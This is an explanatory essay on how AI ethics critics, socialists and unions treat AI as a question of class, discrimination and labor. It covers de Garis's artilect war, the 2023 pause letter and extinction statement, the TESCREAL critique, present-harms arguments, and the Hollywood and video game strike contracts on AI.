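# How AI ethics scholars and the left treat AI as a question of justice and labor

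## The claim that AI sets humanity against machines, and who rejects it

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect the contest between left and right to matter less as machines advance. They think the main political conflict will be between humanity and its machines, or between people who disagree about whether to build a successor to the human species. An account that treats humanity as a whole as the main actor, or as what is at stake, is a species-level framing. Many AI ethics scholars, unions and socialists, mostly in the United States, reject this framing. They argue that AI is part of a much older contest over class, discrimination and corporate power, and that talk of humanity against the machines is itself an ideology that suits the companies building AI.

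### De Garis's prediction

The Australian AI researcher Hugo de Garis made the most extreme version of the claim that AI sets humanity against machines. He wrote in *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), an article for AI Magazine, that choosing which species should dominate the planet would probably be the main issue in global politics in the next century, and he called for a world conference on the matter. In 2008, he set out the full argument in *The Artilect War* for the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for a system meant to match people across most intellectual tasks.

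De Garis began with hardware, extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, down to one bit per atom, which he expected by about 2020. A handheld device that switched its atoms in a quadrillionth of a second would process roughly 10⁴⁰ bits a second. He put the human brain at 10¹⁶, from 100 billion neurons with ten thousand connections each, every connection signalling at about ten bits a second. The handheld machine would then be faster than a brain by a factor of 10²⁴, and a machine the size of an asteroid by 10³⁶. He called such machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and thought them godlike. He granted that speed is not intelligence, and counted on neuroscience to supply the brain's design. His date for the hardware passed with no such device on the market.

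The political conflict starts with household robots that get smarter every year, until the public asks whether to set a limit. Humanity then splits into three groups. "Cosmists" want to build artilects, as the next step in evolution and as a sort of religion for scientists. "Terrans" oppose this because an artilect might come to regard people as pests and wipe them out. "Cyborgs" want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, and the Terrans count them as enemies too. The Terrans could not defeat finished artilects, so they have to strike before anyone builds them. The Cosmists can foresee this and will arm themselves.

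De Garis expected billions of deaths. He extrapolated this figure from only a few data points, the death tolls of the Napoleonic wars and the two world wars. His evidence that opinion would divide evenly came from votes he took at the end of his own talks, which usually split between 40/60 and 60/40.

De Garis likened the artilect question to "Who should own capital?", which in his view had dominated the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and led to the Cold War. In his scheme the species question replaces the class question, and the critics reject this step. Some of his own reasoning supports them. To explain why nobody would be able to stop the Cosmists, he pointed to ordinary political forces, namely an AI industry grown into the world's largest and American and Chinese defense ministries that could not risk falling behind each other.

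### The two appeals of 2023

A milder species-level framing became mainstream in 2023. It had no war between human camps in it, only a danger to everyone.

The first public appeal was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Fortune (2023) placed the institute, whose founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, among the most vocal organizations calling for AI regulation. The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to one. Labs were to use the pause to write shared safety rules under outside audit. The signatories also asked governments for new regulators, oversight of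 large pools of computing power, liability for harm that AI causes and public money for safety research.

The letter combines concerns about jobs and political power with the fear that machines will replace humanity. It lists propaganda and the automation of jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", before nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It also opposes leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", a position socialists could share. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among more than 1,100 early signatories, according to Fortune. The Future of Life Institute also counted Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari as supporters. The number of signatories later reached 31,810.

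The second appeal, a single sentence, came on 30 May from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction is the clearest example of an existential risk, a term that also covers any permanent loss of most of humanity's future. Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlighted Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and the heads of three leading labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed. Other signatories listed on the center's *Statement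 on AI Risk* include Bill Gates, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben.

Unlike the March letter, the one-sentence statement contains no specific demand. The Center for AI Safety kept it short so that experts could voice a worry many of them found awkward to raise, and could see how many others shared it. Its brevity probably also explains how three chief executives could sign it two months after the March letter's supporters had asked their companies to pause. The center said in its press release that it was also crucial to address the harm AI was already doing, but the statement doesn't mention that harm.

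### Seven ideologies with one acronym

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres began to use an acronym, TESCREAL, for seven ideologies that they say form one bundle and drive the race to build AGI. Torres went through them in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, and again with Gebru at a live event, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. Ozy Brennan, who thinks the label misleads, has the most compact definitions, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. In the order of the letters, the seven are:

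- Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for instance with far longer lives, sharper minds or new senses.
- Extropianism was the first organized transhumanist movement, which gathered around Max More's Extropy Institute in the early 1990s and prized perpetual progress and self-transformation.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that people will before long create a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them in nearly every intellectual task, perhaps by way of machines that keep improving themselves.
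- Cosmism, in its modern form, is the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's vision of people who merge with their technology, settle space and in the end re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalism here means a community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and centered on the website LessWrong, whose members try to form truer beliefs and make better decisions.
- Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for the ways of doing the most good.
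- Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Longtermism is what gives extinction its special weight. If most of the people who could ever live would live in the far future, extinction would kill everyone alive today and also prevent all of those future lives.

The list mixes beliefs with communities, and its categories are loosely defined. Brennan treats cosmism as nearly a synonym for extropianism, while Torres admits that extropianism is mostly defunct and keeps it for its influence on the rest. The word "cosmism" can also mislead readers who know it from de Garis, whose Cosmists want to build gods and watch them grow. Goertzel expects humans to merge with machines, which is closer to what de Garis called a Cyborg. The two men moved in the same circle, and Goertzel co-edited the conference proceedings that carried de Garis's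 paper (2008).

### The critics

Gebru is the best known of them. By 2020 she had co-written a landmark paper showing that facial recognition was less accurate on women and people of color, co-founded the group Black in AI, and become co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, as MIT Technology Review recounted in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). That year she worked with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others on a paper about large language models, the kind of system that now runs chatbots. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", published in March 2021, warned that these models pick up racial, gender and Western biases from their training text and that the computing they require causes large carbon emissions. The title describes the models as stringing words together by probability, with no grasp of what they mean.

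Google already relied on such models in its search engine. According to Fast Company, the company wanted Gebru to retract the paper or remove the names of Google staff from it, and she refused. On 2 December 2020 she announced that Google had forced her out. But Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that she had offered to resign and that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", Fortune (2020) reported. Gebru had also asked who had given feedback on the paper, a point of dispute, and Dean would not tell her. Alex Hanna, then a researcher under Gebru, wrote on Twitter that it was "incredibly wild" to read of a boss's resignation when the boss had not resigned. Hanna and 414 other Google employees signed an open letter supporting Gebru, as did 521 people outside the company, according to Data Center Dynamics.

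A year to the day after her exit, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Hanna later joined. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) describes its purpose as research rooted in communities and free of Big Tech's influence. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper in its footnotes as research showing that AI can pose profound risks to society and humanity. Gebru and Bender nevertheless answered the letter with a critical statement.

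Torres came from the other camp, having spent years in the longtermist movement and worked on existential risk before the word "longtermism" was coined in 2017. Speaking with Gebru at an event that Truthdig transcribed, Torres gave three reasons for leaving. First, reading scholars who were not white men made the techno-utopian vision look impoverished. Second, the arguments for longtermism in population ethics, the study of how to value possible future people, turned out weaker than Torres had hoped. Third, many utopian movements that became violent had combined a vision of a perfect future with the belief that the ends justify the means.

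Gebru's reasons are more practical. She told Torres that ten years earlier many people in her field had laughed at Musk's talk of AI as a devil, and that she had been able to avoid the people who believed in it. She complained that by 2023 they were funding and running the companies at the center of the field, and she felt that they were keeping her from doing her job.

Unions reach a similar position from the workplace and hardly need a theory about the far future. Hollywood's writers and actors, for example, were opposing the studios when they went on strike in 2023, partly over AI.

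### What "left against right" means here

The phrase refers to questions about who owns AI, who does the work that it depends on or replaces, and who suffers discrimination because of it. It does not refer to Democrats and Republicans. Gebru's examples at the Truthdig event closely match these questions: companies that centralize power, Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's output and suffered for it, and people falsely accused of crimes after face recognition misidentified them. To the critics, the owner of an AI company and the Kenyan worker are on opposite sides, and a politics that puts them on the same side because both are human helps the owner.

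Their case takes three forms. In the TESCREAL critique, Gebru and Torres argue that the dream of an AGI utopia and the fear of an AGI apocalypse come from the same seven ideologies. Supporters of the argument from present harms say that talk of extinction draws concern away from damage that AI systems and their makers already do, such as discrimination, surveillance, low-paid data work and pollution. Labor bargaining over AI is more of a practice than a theory. Unions treat AI as an employer's tool and negotiate over how the employer may use it. Not everyone on the left accepts the whole case, and Senator Bernie Sanders, for one, has also warned of extinction.

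### Criti-hype

Many of the critics suspect that fear of AI benefits the companies building it. In February 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps those who sell it. A critic who warns that a product may end the human race accepts the company's claim that it is astonishingly powerful, and disputes only whether that power is good. In this view, the extinction statement was publicity for the labs whose chief executives signed it.

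Anyone who uses the word assumes that the warning is exaggerated, but someone has to establish that separately by looking at what the technology can do. A true warning may also be good for business.

People outside the left also use the term "criti-hype". Yann LeCun (2023), then chief AI scientist at Meta, called Vinsel's essay "excellent" and used the idea against the industry's critics, explaining criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology". According to *Start Where the Pain Is*, by Critical Studies of Education & Technology, Vinsel made a related complaint about progressive academics in 2024. He objected that they denounce the injustices of technology in public but prefer to research the latest hyped inventions, which hardly anyone uses yet and which therefore cannot be causing the harm.

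## The TESCREAL critique and the argument from present harms

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL while writing a paper together, because almost everyone they mentioned belonged to several movements at once and listing the movements became unmanageable. The journal *First Monday* published the paper in April 2024. On the accompanying web page, DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they ask how AGI became a dominant goal in AI and what motivates the people trying to build it. So the paper mainly explains why people want AGI. Readers can easily mistake it for a rebuttal of the warnings about extinction, but a rebuttal would need a different argument.

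### From engineering to eugenics

In their abstract, republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers have standard ways of evaluating a system with a specific application, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. Someone testing a passport gate with face recognition knows what the gate is for and can count its mistakes, but AGI has no such specification. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defines it more crudely as AI that can create $100 billion in profits, as Kate Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) noted in *Artificial Power*, a report for the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies.

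Labs can test a general model for particular dangers, such as helping someone make a weapon. But passing such a test doesn't show that the model is safe in its other uses, so the objection has some merit. Many people who fear extinction from AI would agree with it. The pause letter's signatories called for protocols that would make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

Gebru and Torres explain why so many researchers treat AGI as an obvious goal through the history of the seven ideologies, which they say share people, money and ideas. Their usual example of a shared person is the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Torres said at the Truthdig event that Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, anticipates the singularity, helped found longtermism, and ran an institute that for years shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The money overlaps too.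 Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute invested early in DeepMind, as did Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, who later helped start OpenAI. Gebru said that when a group left OpenAI to found Anthropic, most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist and cryptocurrency billionaire whom a jury later convicted of fraud.

Torres calls anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies a "TESCREAList". This definition is broad, since a link can be a belief, a donation or a friendship.

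The argument then goes back to eugenics. First-wave eugenicists tried to change whole populations by influencing who had children, so that the traits they prized would spread over many generations. A second wave began in the 1970s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to alter individuals directly. Its defenders call it "liberal" because it leaves the choice to individuals, though Torres doubts that it would stay liberal in practice. Julian Huxley, president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, was also an early transhumanist. The early transhumanists asked why anyone should stop at perfecting humanity when they could create something superior to it.

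Gebru and Torres say the old attitudes survived along with the idea. Torres found an email to the Extropian mailing list in which Bostrom claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologized for using a slur in it, but Torres wrote in Truthdig that he did not withdraw the claim. Bostrom had also listed the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children as an existential risk. A former effective altruist told Vox that the movement's leaders had tested a scoring system that deducted points from members with an IQ under 120.

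Gebru and Torres conclude from this common descent that "doomers", who expect AGI to kill everyone, and "accelerationists", who want it as soon as possible, share a worldview. Both expect superintelligence and hope that humanity's descendants will fill the universe, but they disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an accelerationist, put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

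Gebru thinks this worldview suits billionaires because it doesn't require them to give up their money or treat their workers better, and it holds that they are needed to save humanity. In her view, talk of "benefiting humanity" hides that some people gain from AI while others are harmed by it. She and Torres urge researchers to stop trying to build an all-knowing system and instead build systems for defined tasks, for which they can write safety protocols.

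### A number with 58 zeros

Torres often illustrates longtermism by comparing the number of people in poverty today with the number who could exist in the future. About 1.3 billion people now live in multidimensional poverty, a measure based on health, schooling and living standards, not on income. Bostrom estimates that the future could contain at least 10⁵⁸ digital people, living in simulations on enormous computers.

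Suppose a donor can either end all of that poverty or pay for research that lowers the probability of extinction by some amount p. The expected benefit of the research is p × 10⁵⁸ lives. Even if the donor counts each person freed from poverty as a whole life saved, the research wins whenever p is greater than 1.3 × 10⁻⁴⁹, a change far too small for anyone to detect. Bostrom has done a similar sum himself. He assumed a 1% chance of 10⁵² future lives and valued a reduction in risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion lives. (The figures actually multiply to about 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times more than he claimed.)

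The donor gets this result only by accepting several premises, and a reader who rejects any one of them can ignore the 10⁵⁸. That many digital people must be possible, and they must be conscious, because a simulation that feels nothing has no welfare to add up. Creating a happy person must be as good as helping one who already exists. The donor must also be willing to act on a minute probability whenever the payoff is large enough, and must know that the research makes extinction less likely rather than more.

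But the case for worrying about extinction doesn't depend on counting future people. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people who are alive now, so lowering its probability by one percentage point would save 80 million of them in expectation. Anyone who puts the danger at a few percent has reason enough to worry. The huge number of possible future people is needed only when the probability is tiny, and Ozy Brennan points out that hardly anyone in the movement reasons from tiny probabilities, because most expect powerful AI well before 2100. Gebru did hear that reasoning more than ten years before the Truthdig event, when a visitor to an effective altruism conference told her that even a minuscule chance of a murderous superintelligence outweighed everything else, given how many people might live in the future.

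### Objections to the label

Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that an outsider could easily miss, just as Republicans and Democrats both take elections and free speech for granted. But Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Others work on preventing pandemics and spend a fifth of their salary on malaria nets. Torres had already conceded in Truthdig that not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views, but added that the most influential figures often champion them. This is a fair defense of criticizing Bostrom or Musk, but it doesn't justify applying the label to effective altruists who buy malaria nets.

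Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is factual. People who think AI may cause extinction within 30 years worry about AI, and people who don't may worry more about climate change. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it", Brennan writes, but contradicts this by the end of the essay, where the dispute is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. The factual explanation fits the question of whether AI is dangerous, but Gebru and Torres asked why anyone wants to build AGI, and the explanation about utopia fits that question.

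James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, object to the TESCREAL critique from the left. *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* compares the idea that these philosophies form a bundle to a conspiracy theory about a Silicon Valley cabal. Hughes and Sennesh share some of the criticisms of the tech elite, but they argue that each of the philosophies has a progressive wing and that a left that condemns them wholesale abandons the future to its opponents. They returned to the theme on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), where the discussion turned to what could replace "bourgeois futurism".

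The charge that the TESCREAL critique is a conspiracy theory is about half right. Conspiracies are secret, whereas Gebru and Torres mostly cite published papers, public donations and a mailing list. But Torres also wrote that little of what is going on in AI makes sense outside the TESCREAL framework. Almost anything can count as evidence for a theory that broad, including both an investor who builds AI and a researcher who wants to stop him. The acronym has still spread on the left. *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), an article in the British socialist magazine *Tribune*, relied on Torres to explain what technology billionaires believe.

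Torres replies that a person can care about future generations, and so about climate change and nuclear waste, without believing we have a duty to colonize space and fill it with people. Gebru adds that many non-Western societies have long planned for their descendants. Brennan finds this vague and says Torres has called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation without explaining what would happen to people who need ventilators.

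Since 2025 Torres has concentrated on what they call "pro-extinctionism", the view that our species should give way to digital or other posthuman successors. The charge depends on distinguishing extinction that leaves nothing behind from extinction in which something else takes humanity's place. Torres argues that many people in the bundle dread only the first kind. This focus moves Torres, one of the critique's two originators, much closer again to a species-level framing. Torres is a Terran in de Garis's terms and, according to Brennan, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres's argument is still partly about class, however, because they regard the replacement of humanity as the project of a small and wealthy group.

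### Belief or profit

A socialist might ask why anyone needs seven ideologies to explain the race to AGI when the desire for profit is enough to explain it. Gebru has sometimes explained it that way too. In their 2023 answer to the pause letter, she and her co-authors called the race "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Torres replies that Microsoft and Google do want profit, but that profit is "only part of the picture" and the ideologies are no less integral.

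Belief explains better than profit why companies began trying to build AGI. DeepMind and OpenAI set out to do so years before anyone had a product to sell, with money from people who already thought superintelligence would save or destroy the world. Profit better explains the industry's scale. Kate Brennan and her co-authors at the AI Now Institute trace its "bigger-is-better" approach to around 2012, when it became clear that more data and computing power improved AI models. Companies that already owned both stood to benefit. The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside, since a chief executive who believes in AGI and one who only wants investment would say the same things in public.

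### What a eugenic ancestry can prove

Even if the TESCREAL critique is right about every detail of these movements' intellectual history, that history can't show that a superintelligent machine would be safe, because safety depends on the machine itself. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and nobody rejects correlation because of that. Gebru acknowledges that Hinton and Bengio did not come out of the TESCREAL movements. She attributes their alarm to the people they associate with, noting that Bengio had talked to Max Tegmark and that a student of Hinton's co-founded OpenAI. She may be right about how they came to be afraid, but they could still have good reasons for their fear.

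*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics, tracing their rhetoric to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. If an idea's origins could refute it, the method would count against both camps.

Ancestry is a better reason to examine particular assumptions, such as the idea that people and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. Gebru and Torres go further, and say in their abstract that discriminatory attitudes within the AGI movement result in systems that harm marginalized groups. This is harder to support, because companies outside the movement also build such systems. In the study that made Gebru well known, face recognition failed more often on women and people of color, but the companies selling it weren't presenting it as a step toward AGI. In April 2025 Gebru and Torres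 discussed the "21st century eugenics revival in big tech" with Anita Say Chan at Data & Society, a research institute. Chan's book *Predatory Data* traces today's commercial data systems, whether or not they involve AGI, to eugenicists' methods of prediction. Those who argue from present harms can therefore make most of their case without the term TESCREAL.

### DAIR's answer to the pause letter

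Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made the argument from present harms within days of the pause letter, in a reply published through DAIR on 31 March 2023. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* begins with their thesis that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They named three kinds of harm. Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a few. Synthetic media, meaning machine-made text and images, reproduce oppression and pollute the information supply. Power is concentrated in a few hands, which worsens inequality.

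The four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real media, and had proposed such measures themselves in 2021, as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. They called longtermism a "dangerous ideology", according to *Ethicists fire back at AI pause letter* (2023). They also rejected the idea that society must adapt to whatever the companies build, and wanted "machines that work for us" instead.

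Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Tegmark, speaking for the Future of Life Institute, answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, complained in Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* that for each problem the letter raised, it described a speculative future version and ignored the version already hurting people.

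### Weak systems, hidden decisions and distraction

The case from present harms combines three claims, and they don't stand or fall together.

One argument is that AI systems are weaker than the companies advertise. This is the theme of Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* (2025), which treats "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term for various kinds of automation. They say the boosters and the doomers believe the same myth, and advise readers to ask what exactly a system automates and who benefits from it. Gebru's example is OpenAI's tool for detecting text written by ChatGPT. People were using such detectors to accuse students of cheating, sometimes falsely, and OpenAI withdrew its own so quietly that few noticed.

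The claim that AI is feeble, which if true would make the fear of extinction unfounded, has held up worst of the three because the systems have improved enormously. In June 2025 Kate Brennan and colleagues still wrote that AI had no profit-making uses even on the horizon. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue had reached $17 billion by the third quarter of 2026, and that the company made an operating loss that quarter after an operating profit in the one before.

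AI Now had protected its main argument against this objection by saying that the industry's course is harmful "whether or not the technology even works well". Its concern is who controls the technology. OpenAI depends on Microsoft, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. During the American antitrust case against Google, OpenAI offered to buy the Chrome browser, which AI Now takes as a sign that even the best-known AI startup can't reach enough customers without a large tech company's infrastructure. AI Now also says that AI is "predominantly used on us, not by us". Ordinary people mostly encounter it when a bank, an employer or a court uses it to judge them, often without their knowledge.

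This leads to the claim that blaming "AI" hides the people who make the decisions. Axbom (2023) drew attention to DAIR's reply, in which Gebru and her co-authors argued that inflated talk of what machines can do makes the machines look responsible, when responsibility lies with the people who build them. If police arrest the wrong man after a face-recognition match, people chose to buy the software and to trust it. This holds however capable AI becomes, because a company that releases a system able to act on its own still chose to release it. But assigning responsibility doesn't solve the problem of controlling such a system, which is what people who fear extinction mostly worry about.

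Critics also argue that alarm about extinction draws attention away from harm happening now. Gebru recalled that when CNN asked Hinton about her concerns, he said they were minuscule compared with his. She also noted that OpenAI asked the US Congress for regulation, then suggested it might leave the European Union when the EU regulated. Kate Brennan and colleagues describe a similar effect on governments, which can treat the race to AGI as unstoppable and so excuse themselves from acting on the systems people already live with. They add that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

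These accounts of attention are plausible, but they don't settle whether attention is a fixed quantity, which researchers have since tested by experiment. They also don't show whether the danger is real, since a real danger can still distract people from other problems. The AI Now Institute has kept to this distinction. In November 2026 its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguished real concerns about AI safety from what the institute called "unsubstantiated extinction claims".

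Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, said in its *Facing a Changing Industry, AI Activists Rethink Their Strategy* that the institute had concentrated on government policy but had come to see that policy would fail without power built from below. She and her co-authors still want strict legal limits on the most harmful uses of AI. But they call worker organizing "the clearest path" to protection, because employees can sometimes decide how their employer uses AI before any legislature does.

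## Labor disputes that treat AI as an employer's tool

Hollywood's strikes of 2023 are the best-known case of workers organizing over AI. The unions treated AI as a tool employers buy to cut pay, replace staff or monitor workers more closely, and they tried to limit its use by striking until employers agreed to terms. Henerson (2026), in the writers' union's magazine, places AI within a longer dispute over workload. Studios were already looking for ways to give more work to fewer writers when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

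### The writers' strike

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) negotiates with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios and streaming services. The writers went on strike on 2 May 2023, and their leaders ended the strike on 27 September, after 148 days.

The guild wanted to bar the studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts, treating AI output as source material, and training AI on its members' work. According to a comparison that WGA (2023) published at the end of the strike, the studios rejected all three demands and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology. AI was one of many issues in the negotiations. The guild valued all its demands together at $429 million a year, the studios' offer before the strike at $86 million, and the final deal at $233 million, so the writers closed a little under half of the gap.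 They ratified the contract by 8,435 votes to 90.

The writers' strike was probably not the only reason the studios agreed to terms on AI. The directors' union got them to agree that AI is not a person without striking. But the studios made that deal in June 2023, while writers were picketing them.

Under the main AI clause of the 2023 agreement, AI is not a writer, and nothing it produces counts as "literary material," the contract's term for the writing that earns a writer pay and credit.

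If a studio has a chatbot produce a full screenplay and then hires a writer to fix it, the studio must first tell the writer that the draft came from AI. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* page explains that the studio must then treat the writer as the first writer of the screenplay and can't pay only a rewrite fee, which is lower than the fee for a first draft. The AI draft doesn't count as source material either, so the writer doesn't have to share credit with it. The studio also can't use the draft to deny the writer "separated rights", the rights that the author of an original script keeps in things like sequels and stage versions. In LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*, a defender of the deal says that AI output does not stand on its own, so a studio cannot treat it like a book it is adapting.

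The rule covers only AI material that nobody has previously published or exploited. A studio could one day publish an AI-written story as a novel and then argue that the novel is source material like any other.

Writers may use AI if the company consents and they follow its policies, but the company can't make them use it. The guild didn't get the ban it wanted on AI training, but it reserved the right to argue that training AI on writers' scripts violates the contract or the law, which leaves the question to arbitrators and courts.

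These clauses protect the pay and credit of writers a studio hires, but they don't require it to hire any. The same contract's staffing rules come closer to doing that, though they don't mention AI. They require at least five writers for a season of seven to twelve episodes, unless one writer does every episode. Before the strike, the studios had refused to make a counteroffer on staffing.

### The actors' strike

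SAG-AFTRA, a union of about 160,000 actors and other performers and broadcasters, went on strike on 14 July 2023 and suspended the strike on 9 November, after 118 days. The writers were also on strike for 75 of those days.

The actors mostly feared digital replicas, computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness. In SAG-AFTRA's *An Important TV/Theatrical/Streaming Strike Update*, the union said that the studios wanted to scan background actors, the extras who fill out a scene, for half a day's pay and then use their likenesses for any purpose forever without consent. The studios had already denied this in AMPTP's *Statement From Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers Regarding False Claim* (2023). They said that their proposal allowed a company to use a background actor's replica only in the film that employed the actor, and that any other use required consent and a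 negotiated payment. In a later AMPTP statement, the studios said that they would also need written consent to create a replica.

The final terms are in SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023), which the union sent to members before they voted. A producer who wants to scan an actor must give 48 hours' notice, describe the intended use in reasonably specific terms, and get consent that the actor signs or initials separately from the rest of the contract. To use the replica in a different film, the producer generally needs new consent and must negotiate a new payment.

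If a producer uses an actor's replica in a scene, the producer must pay the actor's usual daily rate for the number of days the actor would have needed to shoot it. The actor also gets residuals, the payments for reruns and other reuse, if the scene would normally have earned them. The producer must estimate the number of days in good faith. The producer owes nothing extra if the actor also performed in the scene in person, or works for a large flat fee that covers the whole film.

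Background actors get a day's pay for a scanning session if they aren't otherwise working that day. Producers can't use replicas to fill the places that union rules reserve for human background actors.

A company can build some replicas from existing recordings, without the actor present. Axios' *Actors get AI compensation in historic contract* (2023) noted that actors and producers could bargain freely over the price of these replicas, with no minimum. Producers still needed consent, except for uses that the First Amendment protects, such as satire.

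A "synthetic performer" is a generated character that looks like a human actor but isn't recognizable as any particular one. Because there is no real person to ask for consent, the producer has to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". This applies only when the character takes a human role that a union member would have played. A producer who prompts an AI system with an actor's name and a facial feature, such as the eyes, needs that actor's consent if the feature is recognizable in the result.

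### Objections from the members

The actors were far less united than the writers. They ratified the contract by 78.33% to 21.67%, on a turnout of 38.15%. Dalton (2023) reported in *SAG-AFTRA strike that crippled Hollywood is officially over* that some prominent members were still unhappy. According to Backstage's *Breaking Down the SAG-AFTRA/AMPTP Deal Summary*, the actor and filmmaker Justine Bateman was among the critics of the AI terms. Backstage pointed out that the exceptions to consent covered nearly anything done in postproduction, and that studios could still train synthetic performers on actors' past work.

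Some SAG-AFTRA members had asked why the union didn't simply ban AI. In its *FAQs on AI*, the union replied that a ban had never been its goal, that federal labor law limits what a union can bargain over, and that it has no control over companies outside the contract. It also said that no Hollywood union had won a ban on AI training and that the courts were still working out the law on it.

Members also asked whether a producer could refuse to hire an actor who wouldn't agree to a scan. The union wrote, "The short answer is yes". It added that producers had already been making scans a condition of employment, often by hiding the consent in fine print or surprising actors on set, and that actors would now at least know before they took the job. This is a real improvement, but it helps stars more than background actors. A studio that wants a particular star has to listen if the star refuses,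 but it can easily replace a background actor. For most of the people studios might scan, the right to consent therefore guarantees little more than being told about the scan before they take the job.

### Video games and newsrooms

SAG-AFTRA's next strike over AI lasted almost three times as long. Its video game performers stopped work on 26 July 2024, after more than a year and a half of negotiations, and went back on 11 June 2025. The union said the companies wouldn't extend AI protections to everyone who worked on a game. Performers who provide only movement were most at risk, because a company could treat a recording of someone falling or fighting as data instead of a performance. The contract that members ratified in July 2025 requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas. Performers can also suspend their consent during a strike, so a company can't keep generating new material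 from strikers' replicas.

Newsrooms have had similar disputes. In April 2026, unionized journalists at ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative news organization, walked out during contract negotiations in which AI was one of the issues. Because ProPublica has no shareholders, the dispute fits a theory about employers' control over work better than one about profit.

### The Hollywood contracts of 2026

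When the writers' contract came up for renewal in spring 2026, they settled without a strike this time. WGA (2026) announced on 24 April that members had ratified the new agreement by 4,282 votes to 456, with roughly half as many votes cast as in 2023. Their main concern was the guild's health fund, which was strained by rising medical costs and a shrinking industry. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the guild's summary "fairly light" on AI. The contract keeps the 2023 protections and adds one on training. A company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss the license, including any payment to writers, though the company doesn't have to pay them.

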